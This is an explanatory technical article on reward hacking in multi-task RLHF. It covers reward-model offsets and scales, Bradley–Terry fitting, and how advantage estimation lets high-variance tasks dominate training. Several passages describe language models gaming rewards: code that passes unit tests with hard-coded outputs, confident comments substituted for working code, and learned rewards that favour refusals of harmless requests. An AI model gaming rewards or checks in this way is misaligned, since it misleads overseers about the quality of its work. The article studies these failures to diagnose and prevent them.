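# Reward hacking in multi-task RLHF: why shared reward models fail across tasks with different reward scales

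## What is trained in multi-task RLHF, and what counts as reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but can hardly write down as a rule, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. They collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. In multi-task RLHF, the prompts come from several kinds of work, such as general chat, coding, mathematics and requests that the model should turn down. The same weights serve all these tasks, and the training signal for each answer is usually a single number.

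RLHF is now used alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier (a program or a model) checks the answer against a reference solution, a unit test or a rule. The two methods get the reward from different sources but use it in much the same way, so experiments with programmed checks are relevant to RLHF. The major caveat is that a learned score has no known scale, unlike a check that returns 0 or 1.

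### From preference pairs to a policy update

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes the standard recipe from InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on example answers until it responds to instructions. This model then writes several answers to a prompt $x$, and human labellers rank them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Each pair has a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$.

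The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

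A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Adding 50 to every score on one prompt leaves this loss exactly where it was, and since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, nothing in the loss lines up the scores of different prompts.

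Now the reinforcement learning starts. The language model is called the policy at this stage, $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$: given a prompt, it is a probability distribution over answers. The policy writes answers to a set of training prompts $\mathcal{D}$, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm looks for weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

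Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty on that divergence. In practice the algorithm estimates the divergence by averaging $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the sampled answers. An answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty.

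This KL penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer. Exploitation of the reward model gets worse as the policy drifts from that training data, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The penalty limits the drift but does not correct the reward model's scores, and Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason not to rely on it in *The Perfect Blend*.

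With several tasks, $\mathcal{D}$ is a mixture. If a share $p_t$ of the prompts comes from task $t$, whose prompts are $\mathcal{D}_t$, the reward term becomes

$$\sum_t p_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_t,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

This adds a point of chat reward to a point of coding reward as if both were in the same currency.

The algorithm does not use the sum directly. For each sampled answer it changes the weights in proportion to

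$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The first factor, $A$, is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than some baseline. The second is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more probable. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the magnitude of the advantage scales the update. Without a baseline, if every answer to a prompt scored around 8, the updates would push up the probability of all of them, including the bad ones, and only the small differences between those updates would separate better answers from worse ones.

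The two most common algorithms get the baseline in different ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another large model alongside the policy, called a value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is roughly the reward the answer went on to receive minus that prediction. PPO also clips its updates so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy drastically.

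Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In GRPO, four answers with scores 3.1, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.5 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 31, 29, 27 and 25 would give the same advantages. Both PPO and GRPO can remove the reward offset (the average score on a prompt), though PPO removes it only as well as its value function predicts it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes the reward scale (their spread) within each prompt but gives extra weight to prompts whose answers score nearly the same.

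PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO normally keeps the penalty as a separate term in the loss, so it doesn't divide the penalty by the standard deviation of the rewards. This difference also matters when reward scales vary.

### One reward model, a weighted sum, or a reward for each task

"Multi-task" can describe three arrangements of rewards, and a problem with scales looks different in each.

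A shared reward model, as in the classic case of InstructGPT, uses one network to assign a reward $r_\phi(x,y)$ to every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$. The relative weight of coding and chat depends on what the reward model learned, because nobody sets it explicitly.

A weighted sum puts several rewards on the *same answer*: $\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$, where $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. Xu and colleagues describe this as the usual practice before their own work, with separate reward models for different preferences and one fixed set of weights for all prompts. Their objection is easy to see. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may do well on an innocent question and produce a risky answer to a dangerous one. The several rewards need not belong to several tasks at all, either. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trains a model on one kind of work, reasoning over long contexts, and combines a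 0-or-1 reward for a correct final answer with a second reward for mentioning the right entities along the way. (It pays the second reward only on correct answers, because otherwise the policy could collect it by listing every entity in the retrieved passages.)

The remaining arrangement gives each task its own reward, $r_{t(x)}(x,y)$, where $t(x)$ is the task that the prompt belongs to. An answer is scored under its own task's criteria, and the tasks meet only in the weights of the policy. Many recent training runs look like this:

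- *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, describes about 100,000 training samples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Functions check whether an answer obeys the constraints in its prompt, while a language-model judge gives open-ended chat a score between 0 and 1.
- *ZGCM-1* (2026) pays 0 or 1 for a mathematical answer and the fraction of tests passed for code.
- *RLAR* (2026) covers mathematics, code, translation and conversation, and argues for designing the reward function separately for each domain.
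- *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers more than 20 tasks with rules, a model that compares answers with a reference, and a reward model fitted to human preferences.

The last of these shows that one arrangement can contain another. Qwen3 uses separate rewards, but its preference model needs no reference answer and scores a broad range of queries, so it has the problems of a shared reward model. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) uses the phrase "heterogeneous rewards" for the general situation in which tasks have different rewards but share a policy.

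Tasks can also be trained in separate runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains an expert for each domain and then distils the experts into one model, and *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixed training with training separate models and then merging them.

### Reward hacking

Every reward in these systems is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how a proxy can go wrong. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

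$$J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi)>J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot gets a reward of 1 for each. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2) than for cleaning only the kitchen (1), but the owner prefers the clean kitchen (3 against 2.5), so the proxy is hackable. If the kitchen were worth only 2 to the owner, the same reward would not be hackable. This matters for multi-task rewards because the proxy has the right sign for every room and is hackable only because the relative sizes are wrong.

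This definition concerns whether reward hacking *could* happen, and it is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies that choose randomly among actions are allowed, every useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The definition therefore cannot be used to determine whether a particular training run went wrong.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a test for reward hacking that compares the trained policy with a base policy, which in RLHF is naturally the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking has occurred if the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour, but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The test therefore excludes proxies that were nonsense from the start and runs whose results are merely mediocre. *Repairing Reward Functions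 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of two definitions.

The term is ordinarily used somewhat more widely, to mean raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. This includes the part of training when the score is still rising and quality has stalled but not yet fallen below its starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence and finds that reward hacking can occur whether the reward comes from human preferences, AI judges or verifiers. Programmed checks do not remove the problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of a policy that passes unit tests with hard-coded outputs that don't solve the general problem. Xu and colleagues report that learned reward models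 give high scores to wrong answers to mathematics problems and to refusals of harmless requests.

Multi-task training requires comparing the trained policy with the base policy on each task separately. Suppose chat and coding each supply half the prompts, and true quality rises by 10 points on chat but falls by 6 on coding. Average quality rises by 2 points, so a test of the average would miss the decline on coding.

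### Two failures that can look like hacking

A task can also do badly because its training signal is too small, even if the policy hasn't exploited the reward. When a programmed check gives a pass/fail reward, a group of answers that all pass or all fail get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. If each answer passes with probability $q$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $q^G+(1-q)^G$. For groups of eight, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) puts this at 43% when one attempt in ten succeeds and 66% when one in twenty does. Harder tasks therefore give the policy less training signal, which is why that study gives partial credit. A learned reward model seldom produces exact ties, but a task's signal can still be too small if its good and bad answers differ by a few hundredths of a point while answers on another task differ by several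 points.

The goals of two tasks may also conflict. Xu and colleagues use helpfulness on safe prompts and harmlessness on unsafe ones. Progress on either can reduce progress on the other, even if both rewards are accurate. They grant that a large enough model could in principle do both perfectly, since the prompts do not overlap. So the conflict depends partly on how developers combine the rewards and partly on how much the two tasks interfere with each other in the same weights.

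In this example, an assistant is trained half on chat and half on coding, with one shared reward model. The developers also check its code with unit tests that are never used in training, and have people compare its chat answers with the starting model's. All figures here are invented.

| What happens in training | Mean coding reward | Unit tests passed | Chat comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 60% | 50% |
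| Reward hacking on coding | 3.0 | 48% | 60% |
| Coding under-trained | 1.1 | 61% | 65% |
| Coding loses a conflict with chat | 0.4 | 50% | 65% |

In the hacking case, the reward model gives high scores to code with long, confident comments, and the policy learns to write the comments in place of working code. In the under-trained case, coding scores differ so little between answers that nearly all useful updates come from chat. In the conflict case, the reward model correctly favors friendly explanations in chat and files that run in coding. Updates from chat make explanatory prose more likely everywhere, including in the middle of a code file, and the coding reward correctly drops.

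Test results alone would not separate hacking from conflict (48% and 50%), and the hacked run would look best by reward alone. The difference matters because the obvious fix, giving coding more weight, has a different effect in each case. It helps when coding is under-trained. When the tasks conflict, it improves the code but worsens the chat. When the model is hacking the reward, it strengthens the incentive to write long comments, and the code gets worse faster.

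## Why do a shared reward model's scores differ in scale between tasks?

A task can end up under-trained because the shared reward model gives its good and bad answers nearly the same score, while scores on other tasks range over several points. These ranges come from the preference data and the Bradley–Terry loss, not from a developer's choice. Together, the data and loss set each task's scale according to how well annotators agree, but they do not determine the offset between tasks.

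### The offset is arbitrary

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so adding a number $c(x)$ to every score on a prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. That number can differ between prompts. Zhao proves this in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. If $c(x)=5$ on coding prompts and $c(x)=-5$ on chat prompts, coding scores rise ten points relative to chat scores, and no test that compares responses to the same prompt could detect the shift.

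More data of the same kind would not help. When the Bradley–Terry model is used to rank sports teams, and matches link all the teams directly or through common opponents, the scores have a single free constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes it by requiring the scores to add up to zero. In preference data for a reward model, no comparisons link the responses to one prompt with the responses to another, so each prompt has its own free constant.

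A trained network still produces some offset, which depends on its starting weights and on whatever it has learned to associate with a prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this offset on HelpSteer2, a public set of answers that people rated for helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the scores of six open reward models, compared with about zero for the human ratings. Part of the offset is correlated with prompt length. All the released models they tested gave lower average scores on the longer half of the single-turn prompts, though the human ratings hardly differed.

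However, the offsets can contain some real information about quality, even though pairwise training doesn't guarantee that they will. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six models to pick the top 30% of answers from the whole pool in the older HelpSteer set, where people's ratings do vary by prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score beforehand made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), on the training of the ChatGLM assistant, concludes that a high reward doesn't reliably indicate a high-quality answer unless one also considers the prompt and the task.

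Offsets do the most damage when someone compares raw scores across prompts, for example to select data. They matter less for the policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score on a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but rescaling the scores changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

### The scale measures agreement

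Suppose that a fraction $p$ of annotators prefers one answer to another, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two scores. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the actual agreement:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, the gap between the two responses' scores is about 0.4. The gap grows to 1.1 at 75% agreement, 2.9 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. Here the loss fixes the scale of the scores, because doubling them all would raise a prediction of 95% to 99.7% and increase the loss.

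But the unit of measurement is odd. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each annotator perceives the true value $u$ of an answer plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two such biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If the biases on task $t$ are $s_t$ times as large, the same derivation gives

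$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_c)-u(x,y_r)}{s_t}\right).$$

The reward model learns the difference in quality divided by the noise in people's judgements. Sun and colleagues treat this noise as a constant and absorb it into the quality values. That is harmless with one task, but the constant can differ between tasks.

Suppose one task asks for exactly three bullet points and another asks whether to have a knee operation. On the first, 95% of annotators choose the answer with three bullets. On the second, 60% choose a cautious answer over a blunt one. The corresponding score gaps, which are the log-odds of these preferences, are 2.9 and 0.4. The first is about seven times larger, although the surgery decision matters much more to the user. If the scores on each task are normally distributed and these are the average gaps between two answers, the standard deviations are about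 2.6 and 0.36.

Annotator skill alone could produce differences of this size. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who pick the better answer with probability $\sigma(k\,\Delta u)$, where $\Delta u$ is the true difference in value and $k$ is their skill. They varied $k$ from 0.5 to 10, which took the error rate from 38% down to 5%, a range they consider realistic for people. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such labels should recover $k$ times the true values. The best annotators would then give a scale twenty times as wide as the worst, with exactly the same answers. (The twentyfold figure follows from the formula. The experiments measured how good the selected answers were, and not how widely the scores spread.)

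### Why the gaps can keep growing

The formula for $\Delta$ assumes that many people judged each pair. In practice a pair typically gets one label, so the observed agreement is 100% and the gap that minimises the loss on that pair is infinite. The gaps stay finite only because the same weights have to fit many similar pairs, some with contradictory labels.

Some tasks have hardly any contradictions. If the chosen code always runs and the rejected code always crashes, a network that detects crashes can separate every pair perfectly, and widening the gap further always lowers the loss a little more. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.05 at a gap of 2.9 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but never reaches zero. In the simplest case, where gradient descent adjusts the gap directly, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps,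 so doubling the steps adds about 0.7 points. Zhao describes the same tendency in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy itself on preference pairs with a logistic loss, and mentions a variant that sets a finite target for the gap.

On a clear-cut task, the scale depends partly on when the developers stopped training. Stopping early keeps the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses small on every task, but the gaps still differ in size because they open first on the tasks where those responses are easiest to tell apart.

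Label noise has the opposite effect. If annotators mislabel a fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs at random, the score gap that best fits the labels is at most $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, even when the right answer is obvious. That limit is 2.9 for 5% errors and 1.4 for 20%. Careless labelling can therefore make scores on a task with objectively right answers spread as narrowly as scores on a task that depends on taste.

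A larger dataset can make a task's score gaps smaller or larger. It is more likely to contain contradictory pairs, which limit the gaps, whereas a network can memorise a small dataset over several passes and then keep widening the gaps on it. But in a mixture, the larger dataset supplies more of the updates, which can widen its gaps.

The widest score gaps are also the least certain, because a small error in the estimated agreement changes them more. Raising the estimate from 60% to 61% adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds 0.23. Sun and colleagues find the same magnifying factor in their error bound, and advise comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

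### What happens when datasets are mixed

The most direct evidence on mixing comes from *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023). They trained a separate reward model on each of five sets of human preferences: helpfulness, harmlessness, OpenAssistant conversations (OASST1), answers to questions with web sources (WebGPT), and summaries. All five models started from the same small language model and scored the same harmlessness test pairs. The score gaps within pairs shifted in different directions and had noticeably different spreads. Since the starting model and test pairs were identical, the differences came from the training data.

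Zeng and colleagues describe a reward model trained on a mixture as a shared reward plus a drift for each dataset:

$$r_\phi(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\,\tilde r_i(x,y).$$

Here $r^*$ stands for the preferences that all $K$ datasets share, $\tilde r_i$ for the preferences specific to dataset $i$, and $\lambda_i$ for that dataset's weight. The loss falls whenever the total score gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, regardless of which term widens it, so training enlarges the dataset-specific terms along with the shared one. The paper calls the result "over-rewarding", meaning that ordinary reward models give some answers extreme scores. The decomposition is useful but can't be checked directly, because the labels don't show which part of a preference is shared.

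If developers simply pool the data, $\lambda_i$ is dataset $i$'s share of the pairs. The summaries had 92,858 training pairs and WebGPT had 17,106, so summaries would have counted more than five times as much. The experiments avoided this by resampling each set to about 40,000 pairs. The proposed remedy, called MORE, goes further and recomputes the weights for every batch. It takes the gradient of each dataset's loss at the reward model's last layer and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

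$$\lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\nabla\mathcal L_i\Big\|^2,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

A dataset with a large gradient in a direction of its own gets a small weight.

Zeng and colleagues judged the scores by expected calibration error. They sorted test pairs into ten bins by the confidence that the score gap implies, compared that confidence with the model's accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences. The table gives this error in percentage points over the five test sets.

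| Reward model built on | Separate models | Mixed data | Mixed data with MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 3.3 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Mixing the five datasets made calibration worse at every model size. It also cut accuracy on the smallest model, from 65.5% to 62.4%, but raised it slightly on LLaMa2-7B, from 69.3% to 70.1%. Larger models could evidently rank answers well on all five sets at once, but their score gaps were no better calibrated than those of the small models, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem.

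The evidence that mixing makes scores more extreme is much weaker, so it is safer to conclude only that mixing distorted the scale. Zeng and colleagues also report the average size of the outlying gaps on the helpfulness and harmlessness tests for three model sizes. Among the outliers that favoured the better answer, mixing reduced the average in five of the six cases and increased it only for LLaMa2-7B on harmlessness, from 1.07 to 1.21. Even a gap of 1.21 implies only 77% confidence. Higher calibration error doesn't show that scores became more extreme either, because it can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. These reward models also saw their data only once, so they had little time to develop the large gaps that longer training on separable pairs can produce.

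The claim that better calibration improves the language model has a similar problem. Zeng and colleagues had the Alpaca model write four answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with MORE's choices in 45% of comparisons and the model trained with the ordinary mixed reward in 32%, with the rest tied. But picking the best of four depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing them doesn't change the choice. Sun and colleagues stress this when they argue that a reward model need only rank answers correctly. MORE must therefore have ranked some of Alpaca's answers differently from the ordinary mixed reward. The experiment does not show how the scale would affect reinforcement learning, where the size of a score also matters.

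### Would comparing answers across prompts help?

If within-prompt pairs leave the offset open, an obvious idea is to ask annotators whether *this* answer to *this* prompt is better than *that* answer to *that* one. The score difference is then

$$r_\phi(x_1,y_1)-r_\phi(x_2,y_2),$$

and adding $c(x)$ changes it by $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$, so the labels do constrain the offset. With enough such pairs to link all the prompts, only one free constant remains for the whole dataset.

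Sun and colleagues find nothing in the theory that requires both answers in a comparison to come from the same prompt. They mix prompts to get more accurate labels. Two random answers to one prompt are often nearly equally good, so the annotator's choice is close to a guess. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and Sun and colleagues prove under fairly mild assumptions that annotators label such pairs correctly more often.

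Sun and colleagues ran experiments with 40,000 simulated comparisons, six base models and the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better answers than those trained on ordinary pairs, especially when the ordinary pairs were near-ties. Cross-prompt pairs were much less necessary when the researchers instead paired the best and worst of ten answers to a prompt.

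This is good evidence about ranking but poor evidence about offsets. The annotator in these experiments was another reward model, which can compare any two answers because it scores each one. If that model learned from within-prompt pairs, as reward models usually do, its own offsets are arbitrary, and the new reward model would copy them. The test also involved choosing among answers to one prompt, where offsets cancel. And each pair came from within a single dataset, so the experiments did not compare answers from tasks as different as writing a database query and writing a condolence letter.

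Human annotators would struggle to compare answers to two different prompts, because they would have to judge each answer by its own standard and then compare the verdicts. If they were confused and split evenly, the reward model would learn that the answers were equally good. They might also favour answers to easy prompts, which would teach the model to score the prompt. Each such pair would also use money that could have paid for a pair of answers to the same prompt.

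Developers who already have absolute ratings can anchor the offset with less effort by using them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers, with and without a term that pulls a prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points out of 4, while accuracy within prompts fell only from 76.1% to 75.3%. However, ratings may also differ in scale between tasks, because a 3 from someone who grades code may not mean the same as a 3 from someone who grades poems.

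Even a perfect fix for the offset would leave much of the difference in scale. No matter how the developers align the average scores of the bullet-point and knee tasks, a gap of 2.9 on the bullet-point task still correctly predicts 95% agreement.

### Is a wide spread just confidence?

One could defend the raw scores because they reflect how much annotators agree. If annotators agree about bullets and disagree about knees, the reward model should be more confident about bullets, and it seems sensible for the policy to learn more from judgements that are likely to be right. The scores forecast annotators' choices fairly well. Even the mixed LLaMa2-7B model's forecasts were off by only about six percentage points on average, on test pairs like those it had trained on.

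However, the policy's training treats the forecast as an amount of value. The score gap exaggerates even confidence when agreement is high. At 95% agreement, the better answer has an edge of 45 percentage points over a coin toss, and at 60% it has an edge of 10. The first edge is 4.5 times the second, but the score gap is about seven times as large. Going from 95% to 99.9% adds only five points to the edge but more than doubles the gap, from 2.9 to 6.9. This is one argument for converting scores into win probabilities before using them as rewards.

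A narrow score gap is also ambiguous. A 60–40 split can mean that everyone finds the two answers about equally good, or that 60% strongly want a short answer and 40% strongly want a detailed one. Both produce a gap of 0.4, but the wrong choice matters little in the first case and annoys many people in the second. Sun (2024) similarly objects in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that reward modelling keeps the score and discards the variation in people's evaluations, and suggests learning a variance as well.

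Developers can also ask annotators *how much* better an answer is. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward models for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, used a loss with a margin $m$, larger for pairs whose answers clearly differed. Replacing $\Delta$ with $\Delta-m$ in the loss moves the best gap to

$$\Delta=m+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A serious mistake about a knee can then produce a large score gap even if annotators disagree, as long as the people who label each task mean the same thing by "much better".

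## How does a task with larger rewards come to dominate training?

Suppose a shared reward model's scores average 3 on task A and −1 on task B, and the scores for answers to a single prompt have a standard deviation of 2 on task A and 0.5 on task B. Each task fills half of every batch, all prompts within a task have the same average score, and the developers train on the raw scores. Task A's updates are then about four times as large as task B's, because its scores are spread four times as widely. The difference between the averages favours neither task in the long run, but it can make the updates much noisier, especially on task B.

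### How spread turns into influence

Write $d(x,y)$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable. If the baseline is the average score $\mu(x)$ on each prompt, the expected update from task $t$ is

$$g_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D_t,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r_\phi(x,y)-\mu(x))\,d(x,y)\big].$$

Multiplying every score on a task by four multiplies $g_t$ by four. Two real tasks also differ in other ways. Since $d$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers, the expectation on one prompt is a covariance, and for a single weight $j$ it equals

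$$\rho_j\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_{d_j}.$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma_{d_j}$ is the standard deviation of the $j$-th component of $d$, and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the scores and that component. If $\rho_j$ and $\sigma_{d_j}$ are the same on both tasks, the ratio of the gradients is 2 to 0.5, or four to one.

The policy moves along $\tfrac12(g_A+g_B)$. If the two gradients are at right angles, a small step raises each task's average score in proportion to the squared length of its gradient, so A gains 16 points for every point that B gains. Part of this gap comes from the units, since A improves four times as fast as B when each is measured in its own standard deviations. The policy moves in the same direction as it would if both tasks had the same scale and A supplied 80% of the prompts.

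The imbalance matters more when the tasks conflict. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two gradients. A small step changes B's average score in proportion to

$$\|g_B\|^2+\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|\cos\varphi,$$

which is negative whenever $\cos\varphi<-\tfrac14$, or an angle of more than about 104 degrees. A fairly mild conflict is therefore enough to make B worse. The same formula for A would need a cosine below −4, which is impossible. If the gradients had equal lengths, a small enough step could not make either task worse.

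Methods that only subtract a baseline have this particular imbalance, but GRPO avoids it by dividing by each group's standard deviation. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) warn that tasks with high-variance rewards contribute disproportionate gradients. They trained models on nine kinds of long-document task with programmed rewards, including exact match for finding a fact and overlap with a reference text for summaries. Such rewards all run from 0 to 1, but their spreads can still differ. A pass/fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers pass. If the overlap scores of different summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the pass/fail reward's spread would be ten times as large.

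The problem is older than language models. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found that the size of the training loss varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between Atari games. Rescaling the errors helped most in agents where one network made several predictions with different reward scales. Their agents learned to predict future reward, as PPO's value function does, so a value function trained with a squared error on raw scores will tend to learn task A's rewards first. This leaves task B with a poor baseline as well as a small gradient.

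### What the offset does

Some algorithms use one baseline for the whole batch. REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that needs no value function and can work with one answer per prompt, subtracts the batch's average reward from each answer's reward. *BASIS* (2026) points out that this average may be far from the typical reward for any individual prompt. In the example, the batch average is 1, so a typical answer on task A scores 3 and gets an advantage of +2, while a typical answer on task B scores −1 and gets −2. If the scores are normally distributed, 84% of A's answers get a positive advantage, but an answer on B would have to score more than four standard deviations above B's average to get one.

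This appears to reward A and punish B, but the effect cancels in expectation. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,d(x,y)\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one, so pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the policy gives it changes nothing on average.

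A batch average depends slightly on each answer because it includes that answer's own reward. With $N$ answers in the batch, this multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/N$ on both tasks, so it doesn't favour either.

The noise is a bigger problem. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, split the average squared advantage on a prompt into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}[r]+(b-\mu)^2.$$

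Using the batch average in place of the task's own average raises this quantity from 4 to 8 for task A, and from 0.25 to 4.25, a factor of 17, for task B. If the length of $d$ doesn't depend on the score, the noise in the gradient grows by about the same factors. Task B would then need about 17 times as many answers for an equally reliable update, and task A twice as many.

No real batch is large enough for the cancellation to be complete. Suppose the policy samples one very good answer to a prompt from task B, with a score of 0. Its advantage is −1, so the update makes it less likely and shifts the lost probability to answers that weren't sampled, most of which are worse. On task A, the update makes a mediocre answer more likely. The policy may then sample that answer again, which reinforces it further, and can converge on it before sampling anything better. Later batches don't fully undo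 such errors because they come from a policy that has already changed.

PPO's clipping can also break the cancellation. PPO usually makes several passes over a batch and stops pushing an answer's tokens down once their probabilities have fallen by a set fraction, often 20%. If a good answer on task B has an advantage of −1 and a bad one has −3, both should become less likely, the bad one by more. But if both reach the limit, their tokens' probabilities fall by about the same fraction.

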